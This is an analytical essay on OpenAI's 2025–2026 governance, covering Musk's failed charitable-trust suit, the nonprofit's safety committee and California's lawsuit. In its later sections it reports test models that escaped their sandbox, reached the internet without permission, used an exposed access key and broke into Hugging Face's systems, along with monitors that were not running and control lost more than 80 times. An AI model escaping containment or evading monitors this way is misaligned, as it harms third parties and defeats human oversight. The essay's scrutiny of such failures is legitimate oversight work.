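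Her reasoning makes it easier for donors to argue that an early gift came with conditions, though *Oberly* supports the opposite view in Delaware. But a donor can enforce only the terms of the gift, and Musk's alleged terms did not include safety. They could even conflict with it, since a board might keep a dangerous model closed because anyone could misuse an open one. Safety was also a small part of the trial. Gonzalez Rogers did not let Stuart Russell, a leading AI safety researcher, tell the jury that AGI might cause human extinction, because she thought the testimony would be prejudicial.

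### Standing as a donor and as a former director

Musk, a former director, and Zilis tried to sue on the nonprofit's behalf under Corporations Code section 5233, California's rule against self-dealing by a charity's directors. The section lets relators and current directors, officers and members sue, provided the attorney general is joined in the case. The judge dismissed the claim because Musk and Zilis had left, and past membership was "insufficient as a matter of law". Musk could not rely on the rule in *Turner* because he had left six years before he sued.

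Musk had more success arguing that he could sue as a donor. The Restatement (Second) of Trusts (1959) expressly denied settlors the right to sue merely as settlors. The third Restatement allows it, on the ground that enforcing donors' reasonable expectations benefits society. Gonzalez Rogers followed the newer rule. She cited California appeals courts that treat it as an update of the older one, along with *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005). In that case, a donor had endowed a university chair in heart and chest surgery on certain conditions, and the court let the donor sue after the university failed to appoint a qualified person.

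OpenAI replied that the donor in *L.B.* had kept a stake in the money, because it would return to the donor if the university broke the conditions. The judge answered that the money would have gone to another University of California medical school, so the donor had no more to gain than Musk did. This is a fair reading of *L.B.*, but the donor's conditions were in writing and specified what should happen if the university broke them, while Musk had no written conditions and no provision for a breach.

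OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up any interest in his donations because he no longer owned the money. Some of it had gone through YC.org, which received donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. Later gifts went through donor-advised funds, accounts whose sponsor legally owns the money and takes the donor's advice on where to send it. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument because Musk had advised the funds to support OpenAI and they had done so. She wrote that any other ruling would make a large share of charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

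In a footnote, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's argument that section 5142, the California law listing who may sue over a breach of charitable trust, does not apply to a Delaware nonprofit. She reasoned that OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California, had its main office there and had allegedly breached its duties there. This is her most useful ruling for other plaintiffs, because a current director of the nonprofit could use the same reasoning to bring a suit in California that Delaware might not allow. However, the ruling does not bind California's state courts, and no appeals court has reviewed it.

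### The request to the attorney general

Musk and Zilis had also asked Bonta to make them relators, so that they could sue in the state's name, but he had not answered by March 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted in the injunction order that they had listed him as a defendant because he had not responded to their efforts to add him as a plaintiff.

Bonta later declined to join the case, as The Star reported in 2025, so Musk went to trial relying on his own standing as a donor. In Delaware, Jennings had disclosed her own investigation in her December 2024 brief.

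Both officials had good reasons not to join Musk. They could get concessions from OpenAI directly, and joining him would have tied them to a competitor's demands. A week after the injunction hearing, Musk had bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which Gonzalez Rogers observed weakened his claim that a transfer would do irreparable harm. An attorney general who made him a relator would have had to defend choosing him as a plaintiff.

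### The trial and the verdict

The trial began on April 27, 2026, and covered three of Musk's claims. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and of unjust enrichment, which means keeping benefits that in fairness they should give back. He accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach. The judge had left the antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims for later. More than 20 witnesses testified over 11 days, some of them about Altman's candor with the board in 2023. Musk told the jury that the case was very simple, because "it's not OK to steal a charity", according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

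Musk's best evidence that the founders had misled him came from Brockman's private notes. In September 2017 Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. In November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, he wrote that if they formed a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. These notes show bad faith toward Musk more clearly than harm to the mission, because Brockman was worrying about deceiving a co-founder and about what he might earn.

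Evidence about the nonprofit's assets bore more directly on the mission. After 2019, OpenAI had moved all of the nonprofit's employees and substantially all of its intellectual property into the company. In February 2022, Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft, and one goal was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". OpenAI publicly announced such a plan almost three years later.

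On May 18 the nine jurors decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The first two questions on the verdict form were whether the limitation period barred the trust claim and the unjust enrichment claim. The jurors answered yes to both and, under the form's instructions, skipped the questions on whether anyone had done wrong. According to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*, the claim against Microsoft also failed because without the trust claim there was no breach for Microsoft to have aided.

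The jury was only advisory because Musk's claims were equitable, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers had the final decision and could have rejected the jurors' answers. She accepted them at once and formally adopted them two days later. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes her as saying there was substantial evidence for the finding, "which is why I was prepared to dismiss on the spot".

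Lawyers on both sides read more into the verdict than the jury had decided. William Savitt, for OpenAI, said the jury had found Musk's stories to be "not facts", and that OpenAI was a mission-driven organization. Steven Molo, for Musk, said he believed his client would have won if the jury had reached the trust claim (Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026)). The jurors found neither, and nobody has decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI breached it or whether OpenAI betrayed its mission.

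### How the court counted the time

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years to sue for unjust enrichment. He filed the federal suit on August 5, 2024, so the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the cut-off for the claim against Microsoft as November 2021, three years before Musk added Microsoft to the case.

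The limitations period does not start until the plaintiff discovers the wrong or has reason to discover it. Musk was too late if, before those dates, he had a complete claim and knew or should have known of it, so the dispute was mostly about what he knew.

OpenAI had strong evidence to support its case. Musk testified that he began to suspect he was "being swindled" in 2017. Altman sent him draft terms for the new partnership in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019, and Musk did not reply to either. When news of the partnership came out, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it. In September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had an exclusive license to GPT-3, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

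Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in January 2023. Altman had told him in 2019 that investors "should never expect a profit". No evidence showed that Altman had told him about the transfer of the nonprofit's assets or the details of the profit cap, which OpenAI set at more than $250 billion. The 2023 deal capped Microsoft's share of the profits at $60 billion, but from 2025 the cap would grow by 20 percent a year, doubling in about four years.

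Of the two terms Musk alleged, his argument was weaker on openness. Eleven months before the cut-off, he had complained that OpenAI was becoming less open, so he could hardly say he had not known. He could reasonably say that he had not known how much of the nonprofit had moved into the company, although a donor who had received two drafts could have asked for the missing details.

The jury did not have to name the date on which Musk should have known, but the possible dates show how little room he had:

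| Possible start of the period | Three years end |
|---|---|
| March 2019: OpenAI announces the capped-profit company | March 2022 |
| July 2019: Microsoft announces a $1 billion investment | July 2022 |
| September 2020: Musk writes that Microsoft has captured OpenAI | September 2023 |
| January 2023: Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion | January 2026 |

The trust claim would have been timely only under the last date. Under the earlier dates, even the state suit of February 2024 would have been too late, so withdrawing it probably did not cause Musk to lose the case.

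### Why gradual change is hard on private plaintiffs

If Musk had sued in 2019, he would have been asking a judge to stop something that might turn out well. The nonprofit still controlled the company, the investors had agreed in writing that the mission came first, and OpenAI could have presented the partnership as a way to pay for the computers the mission required. By 2023 he could point to a business with billions in outside investment, but OpenAI could reply that he had known for years where the company was heading.

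A donor in this position has to sue while the harm is still mostly a prediction. Reassurances make the decision harder, because trusting them may lose the donor time, but a donor who doubts them has little proof. The documents that would provide it usually come out only in a lawsuit, which is how Musk obtained Brockman's notes eight years after Brockman wrote them.

Limitation periods exist for good reasons, though. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, under agreements in which OpenAI's entities promised that they were not breaking obligations to anyone else. Thousands of people took jobs at the company. It would be unfair to Microsoft and these employees if a donor could watch all this happen and object only once the business had become valuable.

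OpenAI's lawyer Savitt said Musk had been "sitting on" his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor. In closing arguments, the defendants said his real aim was to help xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Musk had wanted to attach OpenAI to Tesla, and he sued after starting a for-profit competitor. On this view, a competitor brought his claims too late, and the court was right to end the case.

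Musk called the result a technicality and said it set "a precedent to loot charities". That is exaggerated, since a trial verdict sets no binding precedent and the finding depends on what one unusually well-informed donor knew. But limitation periods are a real problem in charity cases, because a plaintiff's delay also harms the public, who have the most at stake and no right to sue. If the one donor willing to sue is late, nobody may ever examine what happened to the charity's purpose.

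The attorney general is supposed to prevent that. Bonta's office has ten years to sue, so it could probably challenge the 2019 transfer of assets until 2029. But Bonta accepted the company's new structure in October 2025 and has little reason to revisit how it came about. Enforcement is therefore weakest when a charity changes slowly and the attorney general is satisfied with the outcome.

OpenAI's other early donors will find it hard to fill this gap, because they could read the same announcements in 2019. They could try to treat the October 2025 restructuring as a new breach with its own three-year limitations period, but OpenAI would call it the last step in a change that everyone had known about since 2019. A donor to a newer AI nonprofit could avoid much of this difficulty with a written agreement that sets out the conditions of the gift and gives the donor a right to regular information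 about how the charity is meeting them.

### The remedies Musk wanted

Gonzalez Rogers would decide the remedies herself, and she began hearing evidence on them while the jury deliberated. Musk's first witness, the damages expert C. Paul Wazzan, had calculated that Musk's donations accounted for $134 billion of OpenAI's value, about 3,500 times what Musk had given. Wazzan had been testifying for an hour when the clerk announced that the jury had a verdict.

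Goldman reports that Musk sought $150 billion and asked the court to unwind the for-profit structure. Musk wanted the money to go to charity rather than to himself. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that he also wanted Altman removed from the nonprofit's board and both Altman and Brockman removed as officers.

Even if the court had found a breach, Musk might not have won most of the remedies he sought. Both attorneys general had accepted the new structure six months before the trial, and investors had exchanged their old interests for stock. A payment to the nonprofit would have been simpler than undoing the restructuring, but a richer nonprofit with the same directors would not necessarily supervise the company better. Removing Altman would have changed who was in charge, but the verdict came before the judge had to decide whether a donor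 can obtain such an order.

### Where the appeal stands

On the day of the verdict, Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A losing party normally has to wait until the whole case is over to appeal, and his antitrust claims were still undecided. So on May 19 he asked Gonzalez Rogers for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would let him appeal early. She had not ruled by August 2026, and he had filed no notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a law firm's account in Chinese.

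The xAI appeal reported that summer was in a different lawsuit, over trade secrets, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) shows.

The rest of the case has little to do with the mission. Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition, partly by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding rivals. In June Gonzalez Rogers expressed doubt about these claims because competition in AI is so fierce. Swift (2026) observed in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* that the trial had already produced a good deal of testimony to that effect. On July 1 Gonzalez Rogers appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. A private settlement could end the case without any ruling on the trust.

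An appeal would also be difficult. The date by which a plaintiff should have discovered a wrong is mostly a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a trial judge's findings of fact. OpenAI could ask the Ninth Circuit to rule that Musk never had standing, which would endanger the part of the case most useful to other donors. If Musk won the appeal, the trial court would still have to decide whether his gifts had created a trust.

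## October 2025 to October 2026: the nonprofit's oversight in practice

Musk lost his case without a ruling on the mission, but two of the nonprofit's directors testified at the trial about how they supervise the company. They were Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, and Bret Taylor, who chairs both the nonprofit's board and the company's.

### What Kolter and Taylor testified

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain published an assessment that quoted both men from the May 12 transcript. Tyler Whitmer, Vivian Dong and Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology wrote it with Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail of Encode AI. They consider the restructuring a major loss for the public, which makes the points they concede to OpenAI more persuasive.

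The SSC has used its power. Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

This is good evidence that executives will wait when the committee asks them to, but much weaker evidence about the October 2025 agreements, because the quoted testimony gives no dates. OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, and by that September it could delay a release until OpenAI had resolved safety concerns, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*. One or both of the formal delays may therefore have come before the restructuring. OpenAI has not published which models Kolter meant, how long they waited or what worried the committee. The lack of pushback could mean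 executives respect the committee, or that it has only asked for delays they had little reason to oppose.

Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor indicated that it did not. He called the company "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety", and the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Nobody expects the nonprofit to run its own laboratory, but the restructuring agreements also require it to supervise the one it controls, and Taylor, its chair, described its work without mentioning that job. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that the nonprofit was only nominally in charge, Bloomberg Government reported. OpenAI's best reply is Kolter's testimony, which is consistent with Taylor's if the SSC does the supervising and the nonprofit's employees work on grants.

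The nonprofit's hiring fits Taylor's description. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion in grants over the next year, for health research and for easing AI's effects on jobs and mental health, and said it would recruit an executive director to oversee them, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). It made its first full-time hires that month, almost five months after the restructuring. They included Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the nonprofit's grants on resilience to AI, and Jacob Trefethen, who runs those on life sciences. Not For Private Gain called these hires promising but found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help the board oversee the company. In September the nonprofit still had no chief executive.

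OpenAI may have lent some of its employees to the committee without announcing it. If it has not, the nonprofit's directors share the blame, because the restructuring agreements entitle them to ask for them. A court would want to know whether Kolter or anyone else had asked.

### Warning signs before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the attack on July 16 and said the company had reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI took about a week to notice that its models were responsible.

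Some of its staff had seen warning signs nearly two months earlier. The June 27 and July 7 dates below come from Not For Private Gain. The other dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its July announcement (2026), which it updated twice.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw or did | What OpenAI had disclosed about the SSC by September |
|---|---|---|
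| Late May | An internal team saw a model using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Nothing |
| June 27 | Staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests but advised that stopping them "was not required" | Nothing |
| July 5 | The security team opened an incident after an internal service failed, and began repairs | Nothing |
| July 7 | The tests resumed | Nothing |
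| July 19 and 20 | Staff investigated a security alert and connected the activity to the attack on Hugging Face | Nothing specific |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its models' role | The company was regularly briefing the committee on new controls, and the committee was overseeing the review |
| July 28 | OpenAI released more findings | The company would go over the results with the committee after finishing the review |

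The committee probably first heard of the problem around July 20, when the damage was done. OpenAI admitted in August that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident had not known about the message board or understood its significance, and that weaknesses in escalating early warnings had contributed to what followed. A report that did not reach those leaders is unlikely to have reached a committee of part-time directors. But OpenAI has not confirmed this or said when the committee was first briefed.

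The committee may also have heard late because of the type of model involved. Kolter described a final review before a model's release, and under the 2024 arrangements OpenAI's leaders briefed the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. But the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Directors who get their information when executives want permission to launch a model can miss a dangerous test, however strictly they review launches.

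That resembles *Marchand*, where no rule required an ice cream maker's managers to tell the board about contamination. OpenAI's directors are in a better position because they have a safety committee, and it has delayed models. A plaintiff would struggle to prove that the directors utterly failed to create a reporting system. But they now know that warnings about internal tests can fail to reach them. If that happened again and they had not fixed the problem, they would find it harder to argue that they had acted in good faith.

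### What the committee did afterwards

An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in July that the review was taking place "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". The details of that oversight are not public. The committee may have questioned witnesses and set the terms of the inquiry, or it may only have listened to briefings.

The company responded strongly. It shut away the prototype, imposed controls that slowed its research and paused reinforcement learning training on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI announced that it had restarted its largest training run on August 28. These were all safety and security decisions, but OpenAI had not disclosed whether the SSC had ordered the pause, approved the restart or merely heard about them.

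The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reported that OpenAI, in a policy essay published in November, cited a September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Such pauses are evidence that the company sometimes puts safety ahead of speed, but not that the nonprofit made it do so.

Not For Private Gain rated the company "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that its directors consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security. It relies on serious facts, especially the advice on June 27 and the return to testing on July 7, but these concern employees' decisions, and the rule covers what directors consider. To prove a breach, an attorney general would need to show that the question reached the company's board and that the board gave weight to investors' interests. The long delays OpenAI accepted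 afterwards would help its defense.

Outside investigators have not established what the directors knew, which was not part of their assignments. On the day OpenAI published its report, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, published one on why the models behaved as they did. Their team had six days on site over three visits and left much of the reading to AI systems whose judgment it described as significantly worse than human researchers', according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check what the models had done on the two companies' networks.

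### Later disclosures and outside assessors

In September OpenAI published six reports on other cases of unexpected or unauthorized behavior by its models. Staff had discovered at least two of these cases on May 25, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. In one, a model used an exposed access key without permission, and in the other, a model put a file on the internet so that it could cite the file in its answer. Neither was a disaster, but the first warnings in the Hugging Face case came at about the same time, and a committee that saw all of this together might have asked whether the company could still contain its models.

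OpenAI also introduced a procedure for such cases. Employees can flag an incident, and safety teams investigate it and decide whether to publish (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026). Those steps do not include telling the SSC.

That omission could matter because executives and outsiders have already disagreed about what should be reported. Reuters found that OpenAI officials chose not to disclose that the company's models had taken over a dormant German wiki site in the spring. OpenAI responded that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had reported before, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). If executives consider an episode too minor to report to the company's board, Kolter has no automatic right to hear about it either.

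Outside assessors could give the committee another source of information. On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to study its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI says this access will let the assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can withhold material and choose which employees some of the assessors talk to. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September. He also quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask for confidential material to be removed, but not for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavorable.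 If OpenAI keeps to those terms, the SSC will at least be able to read conclusions that the company's executives did not write.

### The safety policy and Astra

OpenAI's safety policy was out of date when the committee most needed it. The Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and does not mention the committee's power to stop a release. It sets no safeguards for models at its highest level of danger, "critical", because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, announced that the company's new model Astra had reached it for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

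Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards, but acknowledged that in August OpenAI had promised to update the framework and had slowed its training in the meantime. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of launching Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control.

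Because the policy was outdated, the SSC had no agreed standard to hold Astra to, though it can demand more than the company's thresholds require. Its four or so part-time directors had to judge for themselves whether the new safeguards were enough, largely on information from the people who had designed them.

### The boards after Christiano's appointment

At the restructuring, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to find a second. In July 2026 it appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but put each on both boards. On September 9, seven weeks before the deadline, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano only to its own board.

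That satisfied the requirement. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a hostile review of the first year by critics who had also written to Bonta in May, calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests that its timing was a public relations move after the Hugging Face incident. The timing may well reflect the pressure OpenAI was under, but Christiano is a better choice than the criticism implies. Before the appointment, Not For Private Gain had asked for someone who could help oversee the company as well as its grants. Christiano is an AI safety researcher, so he can question a test result without depending on Kolter or the company's staff to explain it.

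However, he has only one vote. The nonprofit now has 11 directors, nine of whom also run the company, so he and Kolter need four of those nine for a majority.

The appointments of Vélez and Vince also made it harder to dismiss Altman. Under the reported two-thirds rule in the company's bylaws, dismissing him required the votes of five of the seven nonemployee directors at the restructuring and now requires six of eight. If Kolter, Christiano and four others wanted Altman to go, they would be a majority of the nonprofit's board, but only four of them could vote on the company's board. They would have to use the Class N stock to remove two opposing company directors before those four votes were enough. In October 2025, a bare majority of the nonprofit's board would have had to remove one.

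### Directors' outside interests

Not For Private Gain counts six directors with business ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs the bank BNY, which are both customers too. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers. Altman has invested in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers.

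*OpenAI Report Card* estimates that Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The largest is roughly $1.7 billion in Helion, a nuclear energy company that has been negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. About two months after the restructuring agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and D'Angelo all held equity.

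OpenAI described every director who served before July, except Altman, as independent. By that standard, the company probably meets the requirement for an independent majority. If the other directors knew about the Cerebras holdings and approved the contract on its merits, a Delaware court would probably not overturn the contract.

These ties matter more when the decision is about safety. OpenAI named D'Angelo to the SSC in 2024, and a business like Poe benefits from getting new models quickly. An attorney general could therefore argue that he was not disinterested in a decision to allow a release. D'Angelo has a strong answer, because he voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 while running the same business, and his vote alone would not decide a committee of four.

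More generally, people who buy from OpenAI, sell to it or invest alongside it may tend to assume that the company should grow. No court would treat that as a conflict of interest, but it is a reason to want more directors like Kolter and Christiano, who serve only the nonprofit.

### The first report on the mission

In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no annual report on the company's progress toward the mission, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one by October 28, the anniversary of the restructuring. If it did not, this is the clearest missed commitment of the year, although OpenAI could dispute when the first report was due and could quickly publish one.

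The report would be an obvious place to answer the questions that Kolter's testimony left open. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use it to explain when the SSC had delayed models or required other measures, how the company had informed the committee of the 2026 incidents, what staff and money the committee had, and which decisions OpenAI treats as matters of "safety and security". It also asked for numbers, so that readers could compare one year with the next. The agreements require none of this detail, so a report mostly about medical discoveries and grants, with one paragraph on the committee, might well comply.

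Of the 20 commitments it assessed, Not For Private Gain rated five as met. It rated another eight as presumably met because it found no sign of a breach. It rated three commitments, covering safety decisions, resources for the nonprofit and independent directors, as potentially broken. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. Christiano's appointment has since fulfilled one of these four.

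Having to presume so much is itself a problem. For instance, the public cannot tell whether the company signed the contract that gives the SSC its approval right, whether its three committees of independent directors exist, or whether its executives have been meeting Bonta's staff. Bonta can find all of this out, and may already have, but everyone else has to rely on him to notice a breach.

### What a stock market listing could change

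During the trial, OpenAI was preparing to go public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. In August, its finance chief told employees it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. By September, Financial Express was describing the listing as delayed.

A listing would not by itself end the nonprofit's control, because the Class N stock would keep its rights unless the nonprofit agreed to change them. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that those rights, and the SSC's contract with the company, will survive the listing. It also wants the nonprofit to publish any approval it gives related to the sale.

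The nonprofit's ordinary stake would shrink if the company issued new shares, as it may already have done. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money. If all of that bought new shares, the nonprofit's 26 percent fell to about 22.3 percent:

26% × (852 − 122) ÷ 852 ≈ 22.3%

As the nonprofit's stake shrinks, other stockholders can more easily reach the two-thirds vote needed to remove a director, though the nonprofit would still choose the replacement. Assuming one vote per share, they would have needed about 90 percent of the shares not held by the nonprofit in October 2025, and would need about 86 percent now. Each new sale of shares would lower that figure.

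OpenAI has also proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5 percent stake. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not explained whether its share would come from new stock or from existing holders such as the nonprofit. At the March valuation, 5 percent was worth about $43 billion. If the nonprofit supplied the whole stake, a charity would bear a cost that other investors avoided, and an attorney general would have good reason to object.

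The larger effect would probably be on how directors behave. At present the SSC can delay a model without the public knowing. In a listed company, a long delay to an important product could move the share price, and the company might have to disclose it. Outsiders would then learn much more about the committee than they did from the trial. But its members would also see investors react immediately to their caution, and any fall in the share price would reduce the value of the nonprofit's own shares. Members are supposed to ignore stockholders' interests in these decisions, which would be harder when they could see the losses.

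A listing would also draw more scrutiny to the directors' outside interests, because companies that sell shares to the US public must disclose significant dealings with their directors and executives. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, ten state attorneys general have already asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, to look into Altman's dealings before OpenAI lists, and a House of Representatives committee has opened its own investigation. Their questions are mainly about protecting investors, but the disclosures required by a listing could also help Bonta and Jennings find out whether a director had a personal reason to want a model released.

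## Autumn 2026: state investigations and California's lawsuit

After the Hugging Face attack, state officials stopped relying on what OpenAI chose to publish and began demanding documents. Within four months, California sued both the nonprofit and the company under laws that apply to any business, rather than in its role as guardian of OpenAI's mission.

### From subpoenas to a lawsuit

The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena in August under the state's consumer protection law. The subpoena defined "OpenAI" to include the OpenAI Foundation and the board members of every OpenAI entity, so an official with no special authority over the charity could ask for the papers of the directors who supervise safety.

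Bonta opened a formal investigation in early September. He told Politico that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He added that he was watching whether AI companies complied with consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law. He did not mention charity law, which is unsurprising because most AI companies are ordinary businesses, but he later left it out of the claims against OpenAI as well.

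California Attorney General Bonta served an investigative subpoena on September 30. His office announced it the next day and said developers must keep their models from carrying out cyberattacks during testing as well as after release. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company looked forward to working with Bonta's office and would provide information about the incident and its response, International Business Times UK reported.

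*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on November 2 that Delaware's Department of Justice had followed with its own investigative subpoena, a year after it approved the restructuring.

Bonta sued on November 16 in the Superior Court in San Francisco. According to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, it was the first state lawsuit specifically over the cyberattacks. Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models had done, and that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem every major lab had identified. In early December the case was still at the stage of allegations. Defendants in California have 30 days from service to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December.

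### What the state has to prove

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims, one for unfair competition under Business and Professions Code section 17200 and one for public nuisance under Civil Code section 3494. Neither claim is for breach of the October 2025 memorandum or of a charitable trust. In the opening paragraphs, Bonta describes OpenAI as "a leading artificial intelligence business" and does not mention its mission.

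Section 17200 prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the state needs to prove only one of the three. A practice counts as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI meant to deceive or that a particular customer relied on what the company said.

This is probably the easiest part of the case. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI has since acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", as Not For Private Gain pointed out. OpenAI could argue that its assurances concerned other systems or were too general to mislead anyone, but the judge could settle that largely by comparing documents.

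The state also alleges that OpenAI let its agents enter other organizations' systems without authorization. This claim is harder to prove, because no employee told the models to attack Hugging Face. Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable, since OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and then missed signs that they had escaped. A serious test of a model's hacking ability requires a version that will try to hack, so removing safeguards is not damning by itself. The dispute is about how well OpenAI contained and watched that version.

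A public nuisance is a condition that does substantial and unreasonable harm to a community or a considerable number of people. According to International Business Times UK, Bonta argues that any benefit to society from unsafe tests does not justify the danger to companies, public bodies and people online. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) lists power grids, hospitals and banks among the things that could be at risk.

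So far, though, the known victims are particular organizations, such as Hugging Face and the Australian government websites from which OpenAI's models allegedly took non-public data in June. OpenAI can argue that the state is calling a risk a nuisance, and that the public benefits when a developer finds out what its models can do before releasing them. It can also point to the stronger safeguards it has adopted since July. The state's best reply is its claim, which it attributes to OpenAI's own figures, that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That looks more like a continuing condition than an accident, though the figure counts losses of control, not successful attacks.

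The objection that California has singled out OpenAI has some basis. Anthropic's and Meta's models have also broken into outside systems, and Bonta said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But a company generally cannot defend itself by showing that the state has not sued its competitors. If every major lab had identified the problem, OpenAI would also have a harder time arguing that nobody could have foreseen it.

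### Money and court orders

The state wants injunctions, the return of money obtained through unfair competition, the surrender of any profits from it, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. The total depends on how the court counts violations:

| If one violation is | Number | Penalty for each defendant |
|---|---|---|
| One loss of control during testing | 80 | $200,000 |
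| One action by the agents in the Hugging Face attack | 17,000 | $42.5 million |
| One person who received a misleading assurance about safety | 1 million, for illustration | $2.5 billion |

The first amount would be negligible for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. An injunction could matter more. For example, a judge could require OpenAI to run its monitors on every dangerous test, or to stop testing when staff see agents communicating outside their sandboxes. No executive is a defendant, but an order against a corporation normally also binds officers who know about it, and an officer who defied it would risk punishment for contempt.

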